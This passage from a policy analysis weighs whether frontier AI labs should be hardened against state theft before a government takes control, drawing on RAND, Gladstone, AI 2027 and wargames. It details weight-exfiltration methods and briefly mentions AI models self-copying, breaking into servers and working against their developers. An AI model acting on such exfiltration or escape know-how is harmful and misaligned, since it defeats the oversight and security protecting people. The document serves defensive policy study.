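These exceptions make sense when a delay could lead to deaths and the secrets will soon be out of date. They are much riskier for model weights, because a thief who copies the weights during a six-month exception still has them after it ends. The exceptions would also be easy to obtain in a hurried takeover, because the authorising official usually works for the agency that wants to use the system and would be under pressure to sign.

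### Whether the rule would cover a lab's weights

Most frontier weights fall outside this rule today. The 2009 executive order on classification allows information to be classified only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. According to a House Republican Policy Committee summary (2026), the additional rules for national security systems apply to systems that the government runs, or that others run on its behalf, for purposes such as intelligence or military command. A company's own training cluster is normally not such a system.

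An agency that uses a frontier model does not have to authorise the systems on which the lab develops it. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) point out in the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* that agencies reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through approved cloud services. The developers can therefore serve the government without applying its full set of controls to their own development systems. A spy can then attack the copy of the model at the lab instead of the one in the approved cloud.

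A transfer of control could bring the weights under the rule, since a government that owned or controlled them could classify them. If it did so on the first day, the weights would be on unauthorised systems in unaccredited buildings, and most of the people working on them would lack clearance. Officials would have to stop the work, grant exceptions for almost everything or postpone classification until the lab was ready. Postponing seems most likely, and it would leave the lab without the rule's protection when it was least secure.

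Nuclear law has a rule that fits transfers better. The Atomic Energy Act bars any transfer of control of a reactor licence, direct or indirect, voluntary or involuntary, unless the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds that the transfer complies with the act and consents in writing. Congress could write a similar rule for frontier labs, with an agreed security level as a condition of consent. It would also have to decide whether the president could override the rule in an emergency.

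### Security duties in the main US proposals

Mitch and colleagues examined seven US systems for enforcing security, in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They then sketched three that could apply to AI developers.

| | Government-enforced standards | Authorisation for federal use | Industry certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers above a threshold of training compute | Developers whose models agencies use | Developers that volunteer |
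| Legal basis | New law | White House guidance and procurement rules | Agreement among companies |
| Security aim | Roughly SL3 for basic controls, up to SL4 for the strictest | Depends on how sensitive the use is | Whatever the members agree on |
| Checks | Inspections, audits and government test attacks | Scans and outside audits | Scans and outside audits |
| Main penalties | Fines and a halt to training or release | Loss of federal business | Loss of the certificate |

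Only the government-enforced system would have a realistic chance of bringing every leading lab close to state-actor-level security. Its highest tier would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The regulator could give a lab 30 days to fix a critical failure, then impose fines that start at $10 million and grow daily, up to a cap of perhaps 2 percent of annual revenue. But the strictest standards are meant to reach only SL3 to SL4, so a lab could comply fully and still be vulnerable to a top-priority state operation. A government that wanted SL5 before a transfer would have to require more.

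All three systems place their duties on developers. If an agency took over a lab, Congress would need to explicitly extend those duties to the agency, and a regulator inside the Commerce Department would have to enforce them against another part of the executive branch. Congress can also let such systems expire, as it did in July 2023 with the chemical-plant programme, one of those in the study.

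OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published on the same day as the executive order, proposes a lighter federal law. Developers would have to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insider threats, and report unauthorised access to sensitive weights. That reporting duty would be broader than the one in California's current law, which covers the theft of weights only if it results in death or injury. Large developers would also pay for a yearly independent audit.

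The blueprint names no security level or class of attacker, so an auditor could confirm that a lab has protections without judging whether they would stop a state. "Unreleased" could also mean either all weights that a company has not published or only those of models that customers cannot use yet. On the second reading, the duty would end when a model went on sale, although its weights would be just as useful to a thief.

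OpenAI also wants CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but not to have the power to block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. That may be reasonable for a product launch, since the company can withdraw the model later, but it would be a poor rule for a transfer that involves copying the weights, because copying can't be undone.

### Who could certify a lab before a transfer

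No US body has the job of certifying that a frontier lab can resist a state, but several could do part of it. DCSA already investigates companies for facility clearances, and intelligence agencies accredit SCIFs. The NSA has hackers who could mount realistic test attacks on a lab, and RAND's study notes that NSA testers already provide free services to defence contractors. CAISI knows the labs and their models, but OpenAI's blueprint lists funding, hiring powers and access to classified computers among the things CAISI still needs.

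Independence is a harder problem than expertise when the government is taking over. All of these bodies answer to the president. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary signed the June export order. A president who had decided to take control of a lab could press any of them to approve it, or to say that only a takeover would make it safe. A seller or outgoing management might instead exaggerate the lab's security to keep the price high or prevent a government takeover.

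Outside assessors could reduce both problems. Under OpenAI's proposal, CAISI would certify independent organisations, which would examine the security of frontier models among their first tasks. Their staff would need clearances to learn how foreign intelligence services operate, and the lab would have to give them access to its most sensitive systems. A workable arrangement might have the assessors review the lab and the NSA carry out a test attack, with both reports going to Congress as well as to the new controller.

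### Rules in other countries and between them

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Under the accompanying code of practice, which several US labs have signed, a developer states which attackers it intends to resist. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for states. Neither document requires a security inspection before a change of control.

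British law comes closer. Anyone acquiring more than 25 percent of a company in certain fields of AI must first get government approval, and a deal that goes ahead without it is void. Officials have 30 working days for a first review and can extend it. They mainly look at the danger the buyer poses, but they can attach conditions, which might include better security.

For an international body, the closest precedents are rules on sharing military secrets and exporting nuclear material. US policy allows officials to give classified military information to another government only if the recipient will protect it to substantially the same degree. Under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a state may not permit an export until it has received assurances that the material will be protected at set levels throughout the journey. Forethought's plan to split the encrypted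 weights among the founding members protects against theft by any one of them. A treaty could add a rule similar to the nuclear one, forbidding the transfer of any part of the weights to a country until its site had passed inspection. Inspections would have to continue afterwards, because the weights remain worth stealing for as long as the model is useful.

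## Arguments and models about which should come first

US law rarely specifies whether a lab must be secure before the government takes control of it, so officials would have to choose the order themselves. Nearly everyone who has written about the choice wants security work to start immediately. They disagree about whether a lab can finish that work under its present owner, and about how a rival state would react to a takeover before it is finished.

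### The case for hardening first

The most detailed case for putting security first is *America's Superintelligence Project*, by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. The title refers to a possible national effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI that is significantly more capable than people at every task. Gladstone's Jeremie and Edouard Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including lab researchers, former state hackers, data-centre executives and constitutional lawyers. In November 2024 they inspected an AI data centre with former special forces and intelligence staff.

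Their strategy is for the United States to delay China's progress, secure its own labs against theft, and then move towards superintelligence, "but only after we have secured it". They argue that a country has no real lead if its rival can copy everything it does. US intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy freely on American companies, but China's agencies can, so an advance at an insecure lab might reach the Chinese military before the American one. If labs are insecure, more research spending would help China as much as the United States.

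Gladstone wants the work to start early because of its long lead times. Some electrical equipment has a waiting list of several years, and a data centre can take well over a year to build. Several teams had studied whether an existing data centre could be upgraded to resist state attackers, and their preliminary conclusion was that it could not. In the report, an expert who often works with the labs estimates that reaching SL4 would take at least a year and a half to two years, with massive investment. The published SL5 schedules do not include an estimate for SL4.

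Outsiders can check little of this. The public version has many redactions, including most of the plan for delaying China, and it names very few interviewees. Hiding the details of possible attacks is sensible, but readers then have to take some very strong claims on trust, such as that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading US lab. The estimate for SL4 comes from one unnamed person. Perrigo, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, quoted OpenAI's reply that the claims about its security "appear outdated". He also quoted Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, who thought Chinese intelligence services badly outmatched the defences of US AI companies. Allen's view supports the general worry but doesn't confirm any particular break-in.

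The order of steps in Gladstone's plan also concerns research more than control. Gladstone calls for security before further progress and, as Perrigo notes, doesn't argue for or against a national project. A government could take over a lab, pause its most sensitive work and harden it without departing from the plan. Gladstone also insists that intelligence agencies help design the data centres and chips from the start, which would give the state a role long before the lab was secure. The report therefore strongly supports early hardening, but it gives much less reason to leave a lab in private hands until it is secure.

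Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a similar argument in a widely read manifesto in June 2024. He thought labs had to protect algorithmic secrets immediately, because researchers were already developing the methods behind future models. The weights would matter most later, once a model could do AI research by itself. If China stole that model, it could automate its own research at once, and an American lead of one or two years might shrink to a month or two. Aschenbrenner wanted to preserve the lead partly to give developers time to make their systems safe.

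He also answered the complaint that security slows research. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown alone falls behind its competitors, he argued, but if all US labs accept it, the country keeps 90 percent of its speed and no longer gives away the results. He added that a lab that tightens security gradually will lose less time than one that has to impose every measure at once in a crisis.

Aschenbrenner predicted that without better security, key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in mid-2026, and outsiders still cannot tell whether he was right. Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones, but either leaks or their own good research could explain that. Gladstone itself credits the Chinese lab DeepSeek with three simple techniques that together made its training more than ten times as efficient, and DeepSeek then published them.

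### How a rival might react to an announcement

A government could not hide a takeover for long if it led to a large national project. Everyone Gladstone consulted on this point agreed that the project's energy use would reveal it. Intelligence specialists also advised against splitting the project among several sites to make it less visible, because they thought spies could get at the cables between the sites. A plan for transferring control should therefore assume that foreign governments will know about the transfer even if nobody announces it.

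Those governments might sabotage AI projects as well as steal from them. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state would do this if it expected a rival to gain overwhelming power from superintelligence. It might begin with covert cyberattacks and eventually bomb data centres. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and hoped the threat of sabotage would discourage every state from racing. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* defends the idea and explains that the fear could be so strong because a country with sole access to superhuman scientists might develop weapons that make its rivals' nuclear deterrents useless.

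If this is right, taking over a leading lab would be unusually provocative, because it would look like a bid for power, whereas a company that trains a larger model may only want more customers. Rivals have few other reliable signs to go by. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that foreign services can count chips and data centres, but that hardware alone does not show how close a country is to superintelligence. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior US officials in January 2025 because better methods had made up for much weaker hardware. A government that cannot see its rival's real progress may read too much into a public event such as a takeover and attack over a false alarm.

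Sabotage would also make theft easier. Gladstone warns that if an attacker disables the secure data centre, the project must either stop or move to a less secure one. A country in a race therefore has to protect the data centre from sabotage as well as the weights from theft, whereas one that could wait would store the weights safely and repair the damage.

Forethought is less certain about the overall effect of centralising AI development. It agrees that China might respond by attacking earlier and on a larger scale, or even by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the best AI chips. A single project would have more money for security and fewer separate systems to defend. But those systems might have just as many parts, and the government could give the same help to several private labs.

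Announcing a takeover of a lab would add less danger if rivals were already trying hard to break into it. The Cairo Review argues that when labs combine warnings about dangerous AI with calls for an American advantage, China has reason to see the labs as part of a US national-security project. By June 2026, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. China may already treat Anthropic as a priority target, in which case a formal takeover would change less than it would have in 2024.

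Gladstone's claim that China has penetrated every leading lab supports the same conclusion, because spies already inside don't need an announcement to know where to look. Anyone who believes this claim should worry less about provoking China with a takeover and more about how quickly someone can secure the lab.

The sabotage argument can count against fully securing a lab. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a standoff based on threats of sabotage is stable only if security is good enough to keep out non-state thieves but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other. That level is roughly SL3. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on threats of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Securing a lab to SL5 might therefore keep spies out but leave a frightened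 rival with no option short of open attack.

This conflict is smaller than it looks, because a lab can guard its weights closely and still have a data centre that a rival could disable. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest building data centres in remote areas so that an attack would not kill civilians. But a rival also needs to see how far the project has progressed, and AI Frontiers notes that spying to monitor progress is hard to separate from spying to steal secrets. Some critics, including Wildeford in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the standoff would work anyway. If they are right, governments lose little by making labs harder to sabotage.

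### The case for transferring first

The main reason to transfer control early is that private owners may never finish securing their labs. Nevo gives two causes. Companies bear only a small part of the damage from a breach. For example, a backdoor that a foreign state plants for use in wartime doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime. Companies also compete intensely, so a lab that spends heavily on security when its rivals don't may fall behind. A government that controlled the lab would be accountable for the wider damage and could accept the commercial cost.

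A former OpenAI researcher told Gladstone that the company's leaders understand the danger but expect only mild punishment for poor security. He stressed that he was guessing. His guess is at least consistent with the labs' published commitments, most of which fall well short of SL5.

The second reason is that SL5 probably needs the state's help. Nevo thinks nobody is likely to build a sufficiently secure AI data centre without US government support, and he proposes that the government own the full-scale sites and run them with companies, much as it runs its national laboratories. Aschenbrenner reported a security expert's view that even a private crash programme would probably fail if stealing the weights became China's top priority, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance of theft below 10 percent.

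A government can help a lab without controlling it, through contracts, laws and public money. Gladstone proposes that the government fund security and oversight while investors continue to fund the research. Most of the energy, defence and security specialists it interviewed, including some in government, doubted that the state could run such a project well day to day. Government agencies have also been breached, which is another reason for caution about government control.

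A rule that hardening must come first would also create bad incentives. An owner who wants to keep the lab could delay the transfer by hardening slowly, and one who expects to lose it has little reason to pay for a secure building that someone else will use. A government could reduce both problems by paying for the work and setting a deadline. It could also take over the lab's security first and let the company keep control of training and use until later.

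The argument for an early transfer is much stronger when the private lab is the danger, such as when it is about to use a model it cannot control. Waiting two years for better security would then make no sense. But a government can stop a dangerous activity without moving weights or replacing staff, as one did when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026. So an emergency can justify transferring authority before hardening is complete, but it rarely justifies sending a copy of the weights to an unprepared site.

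### Preparing the option and moving in step

Nevo's plan to have the tools for SL5 ready before anyone has to use them is a middle course that postpones the choice, because either the labs or an agency that later received their models could use the tools. Early pilot sites could also protect a model at short notice if its importance became clear only after training. That would be valuable if Gladstone is right that the government will suddenly recognise the need for a national project.

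Control may move gradually. The Cairo Review predicts that the US government will first get more information about the labs, then gain a say over training and releases, and then bring selected models into its own classified work. It predicts full nationalisation only if these steps fail or a crisis occurs. A government could attach a security condition to each step. The last column of the table below gives illustrative conditions.

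| Stage | What the government gains | Security that should work first |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Test results, incident reports and details of computing clusters | Protected storage at the agency that receives them |
| Conditional permission | A say over training runs, releases and users | Few people with access to the weights, and two-person approval of copies |
| Operational integration | Priority use and classified development | SL4, cleared staff and tests by government hackers |
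| Full control | All decisions about training, use and security | SL5 at any site that will receive the weights |

This arrangement improves security before each increase in the state's access, and a delay at one stage doesn't undo the earlier stages. It also lets officials learn how a lab works before they become responsible for it. But responsibility could be unclear for years, since the company and several agencies would each control part of the lab. Rivals might also see the gradual process as a takeover from the beginning.

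A crisis could also make officials skip a stage. The Cairo Review names four events that could push the United States towards tighter control: a model with alarming new abilities, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on private models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A Chinese breakthrough would create pressure to act within days, probably when foreign intelligence services were most active. A government that wants to keep to the sequence therefore needs an emergency version that specifies what officials may control immediately and which copies of the weights must not be moved.

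### A simple model of theft risk

A small calculation with invented numbers can show which assumptions determine whether to secure the lab or transfer control first. Suppose an attacking state has a 1 percent chance each month of stealing the weights from an unhardened private lab. That chance rises to 4 percent if the government announces a takeover before the lab is hardened, and falls to 0.5 percent after hardening, whoever is in control. Hardening takes the private owner 24 months and the government 12.

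Over 36 months, hardening first means 24 months at a 1 percent monthly risk of theft and 12 months at 0.5 percent. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.99²⁴ × 0.995¹²), or about 26 percent. Transferring first means 12 months at 4 percent and 24 months at 0.5 percent, which raises the chance to 1 − (0.96¹² × 0.995²⁴), or about 46 percent.

| Assumption | Risk if hardening comes first | Risk if transfer comes first |
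|---|---|---|
| As above | 26% | 46% |
| The announcement raises the monthly risk only to 1.5% | 26% | 26% |
| The government also needs 24 months to harden the lab | 26% | 65% |
| The present monthly risk is already 3% | 55% | 46% |
| Only thefts after the first year matter | 17% | 11% |

The result depends heavily on how much the announcement raises the monthly risk. Securing the lab first and transferring control first are about equally risky if the announcement raises the monthly risk only to 1.5 percent. If it raises the risk to 4 percent, the government would have to harden the lab in little more than three months to do as well as the slower private owner. Nobody has published evidence that would establish either the present monthly risk or the size of the increase.

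The fourth row assumes the labs are already badly penetrated. With a present risk of 3 percent, the two years a private owner needs to secure them are more dangerous than one year of heavier attacks under a faster government. The two orders are equally risky when the present risk is about 2.3 percent, assuming the risk after an announcement stays at 4 percent.

The last row shows that the better order depends on when the lab trains a model worth protecting from states. If that doesn't happen until the second year, an early transfer has the advantage, because the government has finished hardening the lab by then and the private owner is only halfway through. If such a model already exists, the first year matters most, and announcing a transfer during it is a serious mistake. Algorithmic secrets complicate this, because a method stolen in the first year could help the thief build a stronger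 model later.

The middle course, in which the state helps the lab harden while it stays in private hands, has the lowest total risk. If that help lets the lab finish hardening in 12 months, and its monthly risk stays at 1 percent until then, the total risk over 36 months is about 21 percent. Even if news of the help attracted more attacks and raised the monthly risk to 1.5 percent for that year, the total would be about 26 percent, no worse than hardening without help.

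The model supports avoiding an early announcement more strongly than hardening. A private lab that never hardened or changed hands would have a 30 percent risk over the 36 months, only four percentage points more than a lab that hardened first. Most of the benefit of a two-year hardening programme comes after it ends, so modelling a period longer than 36 months would favour hardening more.

The model also treats each month as an independent attempt, which is unrealistic. A spy who gets a job at the lab may have access for years, while an intelligence service that fails for six months may lack the means to succeed at all. The model counts the theft of a weak AI system as heavily as the theft of a strong one, and leaves out sabotage, tampering and the theft of methods. It also assumes that a hardened lab is equally safe under either owner, although a state project might attract stronger attacks.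 It gives no value to whatever the transfer was supposed to achieve.

### Objections to waiting for full security

SL5 may be unattainable. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought nothing could seriously obstruct a top-priority state operation, and a former Mossad hacker told Gladstone that even people who know the subject underestimate how hard SL5 would be to achieve. A government that refused to take over any lab below SL5 might never act, and the weights would remain with a private owner who couldn't protect them either. Requiring SL4 instead, with a deadline and realistic tests, would avoid this.

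Gladstone concedes that perfect security is impossible and suggests at least making attacks on AI infrastructure difficult enough that the victim can identify the attacker, which makes a threat of retaliation credible. This could deter sabotage, which the victim notices when machines stop working, but it would do less to deter theft, because the victim may not discover it for years.

Delay still reduces risk in the model even if hardening fails completely. If the monthly risk of theft stays at 1 percent under private control and rises to 4 percent after a takeover, the total risk is about 52 percent with a transfer after 24 months and 77 percent with an immediate one. The risk is lower only because the lab spends less time as a declared target. Never transferring control would lower it further, so a government still has to weigh the risk of theft against its reasons for wanting control.

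Delaying the transfer also carries risk. In the main version of the model, hardening first reduces the risk of theft by about 20 percentage points. A monthly chance of about 0.9 percent, over the 24 months of waiting, that the private owner causes some other disaster would cancel this advantage, if the disaster were as harmful as a theft and an immediate transfer would have prevented it. People who think private labs are handling their models safely will consider 0.9 percent a high estimate of that risk, while those who fear an imminent loss of control will consider it low.

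Security also slows research, as both Gladstone and Aschenbrenner accept. Aschenbrenner expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, so a 10 percent slowdown seemed worth accepting. But the lead may be much shorter. Gladstone notes that DeepSeek's R1 matched OpenAI's best public model on many benchmarks at its launch in January 2025. A 10 percent slowdown over 24 months would set a US lab back about 2.4 months, which would be most of a three-month lead.

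A short lead would also reduce the value of stealing a model that is already on sale. Some developers, including DeepSeek, let anyone download their models' weights. If those models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, a thief could soon download something about as good as what he stole. In that case, a lab would have to justify two years of hardening by the value of the models it trains later rather than the one it has today.

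This argument leaves out the models that labs keep for their own use, which may be more capable than any they sell. A lead of a few months could also matter a great deal if those models do much of the research on their successors. Theft may also be part of the reason the gap is small, in which case better security would widen it. A short lead therefore weakens the case for treating every current model as a state secret, but not the case for protecting a model that can automate AI research.

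Secrecy can also protect the people in charge from scrutiny. Gladstone accepts that security will keep the group controlling a superintelligence project small, and that this group might hold more power than any government has had before. It therefore wants checks on the group from the start, and overseers who talk directly to researchers instead of relying on what the lab's leaders tell them. Strict compartmentalization makes both harder. If a private lab introduces it before control is transferred, the lab may become much more secretive while no public body has authority over it.

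Oversight can involve few enough people to keep the project secure. A few cleared inspectors and members of Congress could see the whole project, and researchers could have a protected way to report problems to them. Their access would add some risk of leaks, but without it, nobody outside the project could tell whether the secrecy was meant to stop spies or to shield managers from criticism. Outsiders already face a smaller version of this problem with the White House's secret framework for early access to models.

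An international transfer could change which attackers matter. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, has suggested that the United States use its lead to build a global system of AI governance that might include China, according to The Cairo Review. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Such inspectors would not need a copy of the weights. But if the new body trained or ran frontier models, and Chinese officials helped run it, a plan to keep Chinese intelligence away from the models would hardly make sense.

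Membership in a joint project might make China less likely to sabotage it, since China would share in the results. But none of the national security professionals that Gladstone interviewed took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, and Gladstone would consider it only with technical means of verification that are still years away. A joint project would still need protection from criminals, from states outside it, and from any member that tried to take a private copy of the weights. The project could not use vetting to exclude members' staff, so split encryption keys and hardware limits on outgoing data would have to be working before the weights arrived.

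## Scenarios and exercises in which control moves before security is ready

No government has yet taken over a frontier lab, so nobody can study how a lab's defences held up after a takeover. Forecasters and research institutes have instead written scenarios or had officials and researchers act them out. The most detailed written scenario is AI 2027, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published with four co-authors in April 2025. It follows a fictional leading US lab, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent, month by month through 2027.

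### Separate forecasts for weights and secrets

*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) sets out the security assumptions behind the scenario, which Dean co-wrote. He splits RAND's scale into weights security levels (WSL1 to WSL5) and secrets security levels (SSL1 to SSL5). A lab reaches a given WSL if it has a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing its best model's weights in under two months. It reaches a given SSL if it has the same chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from getting more than 1 kilobyte of the 10 most useful kilobytes of the past month's research.

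These tests are more precise than RAND's but narrower. RAND's OC5 operations can last several years, whereas a theft that took three months would not count against a WSL5 lab. The short window makes sense in a scenario where models go out of date within months. In the definitions, Dean also roughly compares the sizes of weights and methods, with about 2 terabytes a month for the weights and 1 kilobyte for the secrets. That is a ratio of about two billion, though he gives it as a million.

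| | Dec 2024 | Dec 2025 | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain, weights | WSL2 | WSL2 | WSL3 | WSL3 | WSL4 | WSL5 |
| OpenBrain, secrets | SSL1 | SSL2 | SSL2 | SSL3 | SSL3 | SSL5 |
| DeepCent, weights | WSL0 | WSL1 | WSL3 | WSL4 | WSL4 | WSL5 |
| DeepCent, secrets | SSL0 | SSL0 | SSL1 | SSL2 | SSL4 | SSL4 |
| OpenBrain staff with access to the main secrets | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
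| Spies or coerced people among them | 5 | 10 | 20 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dean's text and table are inconsistent about the last step in securing secrets. In the text, OpenBrain reaches SSL5 in 2028, after another three to six months of work.

Moving from WSL3 to WSL5 takes about 12 months in this forecast, much faster than in the published SL5 schedules. The forecast assumes a top-priority government effort and AI systems that do much of the security work. Dean based the 12-month figure partly on polls. In January 2025, about ten security professionals gave a 33 percent chance that the US government would urgently bring security to SL5 within six months if it learned that China had stolen a model with strong hacking skills. In an earlier poll, 15 of 27 people rejected the idea that even a programme with more than $100 billion could secure a whole frontier project in under six months.

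The January group also gave a 41.5 percent chance that OpenAI's Stargate cluster, or one of similar size, would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate because AI progress and government involvement are both unusually fast in the scenario. His forecast of WSL5 in December 2027 therefore assumes that pace.

### A theft followed by a gradual takeover

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain shows the government Agent-2, an unreleased model that is nearly as good as the best human hackers, in February 2027. Somebody suggests nationalising the company. The president declines and instead adds security requirements to the company's defence contract, but China steals the model's weights before the requirements can help.

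The thieves use an insider's administrator credentials, which he may have given up willingly, under pressure or by mistake. They extract encryption keys from a server that uses confidential computing, then start a routine update or wait for one. About 25 servers each send out roughly 4 percent of the model. At just under 1 gigabyte per second, each piece leaves in a couple of minutes, and the whole active operation takes less than two hours. In the scenario, the model is about 3 terabytes, while Dean's table lists frontier models at 8 to 10 terabytes around that date. Even 10 terabytes would leave in about seven minutes by the same method. An egress limit like the one in the SL5 draft would increase the transfer time from minutes to weeks or years.

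An AI monitoring agent detects the transfer, and the White House responds by placing military and intelligence staff in OpenBrain's security team. In May the government requires security clearances within two months. OpenBrain sidelines or dismisses some foreigners and some potential whistleblowers, but one spy remains. The White House does not order OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections further until August, six months after the theft. It also wiretaps employees, which exposes the spy. China had closed its main site's outside connections before the theft, which blunts the United States' retaliatory cyberattacks.

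The government gains a formal role in running OpenBrain in October, after a whistleblower reveals that the company's newest model may be working against it. Officials join company leaders on an Oversight Committee. They consider replacing the chief executive but drop the idea when employees protest. By Dean's dates, OpenBrain has reached WSL4 but not WSL5 at that point. Security hardening and the transfer of control therefore happen together, but neither got far until after a theft.

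China starts to nationalise its AI research in mid-2026, before it has secured DeepCent's weights, which are then somewhere between WSL1 and WSL3. It builds a guarded site for the merged project at the same time. By April 2027 DeepCent's weights are better protected than OpenBrain's. The example supports an early transfer, but it only reflects Dean's assumptions that a centralised project improves its security faster and that China will take more precautions because it fears American sabotage.

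### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Dean's early forecasts for weight security look about right. He expected the leading US startups to stay at WSL2 until 2026 and reach WSL3 by the end of that year. Outside judgments in 2025 and 2026, which are a weak test of the forecast, placed the labs at roughly those levels or slightly higher. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported in January that experts still saw many labs' security as closer to that of universities or startups.

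He expected algorithmic secrets to be less secure, at SSL2 through 2026, a level too low to stop insiders reliably. The bugging case at OpenAI and the entry into Anthropic's business systems are consistent with that expectation, although neither is proven to have involved the theft of such secrets.

The government coerced a lab sooner than the scenario predicted. In the scenario, the Pentagon quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain in late 2026, and bureaucracy slows the use of the models. In reality, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in 2026, and the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw two models. *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) also describes a June presidential memorandum that promised security agencies the most capable models "without delay". No theft prompted these actions, so a government may take more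 control before it has any particular reason to think about stolen weights.

AI systems also became a security problem sooner than in the story, where OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that Agent-2 might be able to break into servers and copy itself. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though breaking into another company's servers is not the same as escaping with their own weights.

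The part of the forecast about China is harder to check. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, published by the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, alleges that China is taking steps towards nationalisation. Even if this is true, such steps would fall well short of the scenario's single national project.

According to notes on its page, AI 2027 added a year and a half in July 2025 to its median date for a "superhuman coder", a system that outperforms the best engineers at far lower cost. In November it clarified that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI and that its median dates had been somewhat later. In December it corrected an error in a graph of AI progress. If the theft were also delayed by a year and a half, it would happen in about August 2028, in the first year of the SL5 draft's 2028/2029 target. A lab that used the extra time could be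 much better prepared than OpenBrain.

### What happened in tabletop exercises

Few published exercises cover a lab's security while control of it is changing. None of the exercises below begins with stolen weights or a government takeover, though both can happen during play.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between 2020 and 2024. Teams represent the US and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. They race to build transformative AI by taking public and secret actions, and dice rolls determine the outcomes of many risky actions. Theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Governments and labs sometimes combined their cyber defences when they expected a theft, but still lost the weights on a dice roll.

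US takeovers came late in the game, if at all, so theft typically began long before the US government gained control of a lab. The rules contributed to the delay, because a US team that tried to nationalise a company faced extra checks representing opposition in Congress and in court. Takeovers usually took the form of a public-private partnership, in which the company often kept the final decision on whether to deploy the model while the state provided military protection. In one of the facilitators' examples, China nationalises Baidu and immediately gains a decisive cyber advantage. The example doesn't include the weeks during a handover when defences are weaker.

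RAND's exercises are shorter. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours working through a crisis in two turns, usually playing the president's national security team. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of the exercise closest to a transfer of control. In that scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months, then a US company claims to have reached AGI and asks the US government for direct support.

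The players argued about whether the claims were true and what was holding the labs back. They often favoured investment and looser energy rules, and some saw opportunities to give labs classified data. None of the six key takeaways concerns the company's defences against spies. Sharing classified data with a lab at SL3 would give thieves more to steal there before making theft any harder. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass normal government procedures, which could easily include security accreditation.

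*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a huge cyberattack turns out to come from AI agents that nobody controls. Players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI. They also noted that the government would depend on private companies for AI expertise and for information from the affected networks. A government that had just replaced a lab's management might find that information harder to get.

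Other exercises cover parts of the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes one in which participants playing the CIA, the State Department or China faced a possible loss of control at a frontier lab and signs of foreign interference. One participant said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events. SecurityWeek reported on a four-hour exercise at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, in which government and industry experts practised sharing information during an attack on an AI system but did not address its ownership.

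Published reports cover only a small part of RAND's simulations. RAND's Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios in about a year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now mentions hundreds of simulations.

### Ways an early transfer could fail

Suppose a government takes over a lab at SL3 and within weeks starts moving its weights to a state site over a fast connection. The large transfers keep setting off alarms, so somebody raises the alarm threshold. An intruder who already has one account can then copy the weights during the transfers, and his traffic looks like part of the move. AI 2027 describes a similar theft, in which the thieves hide behind a routine update. No known theft of frontier weights has followed this pattern.

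People who leave the lab may keep their access if neither the old nor the new management is maintaining the staff list. In 2018, about five months after resigning from Cisco, an engineer got into its cloud systems and deleted 456 virtual machines, which shut down thousands of customers' accounts for up to two weeks. At a lab, the same kind of access could expose weights or training code.

A spy who already works at the lab could move into the state project with the rest of the staff, especially if the government grants interim clearances to keep the work going. The physicist Klaus Fuchs was passing secrets from Britain's atomic research to the Soviet Union when Britain sent him to join the American bomb project in 1943. The Americans relied on British vetting, and he continued spying at Los Alamos.

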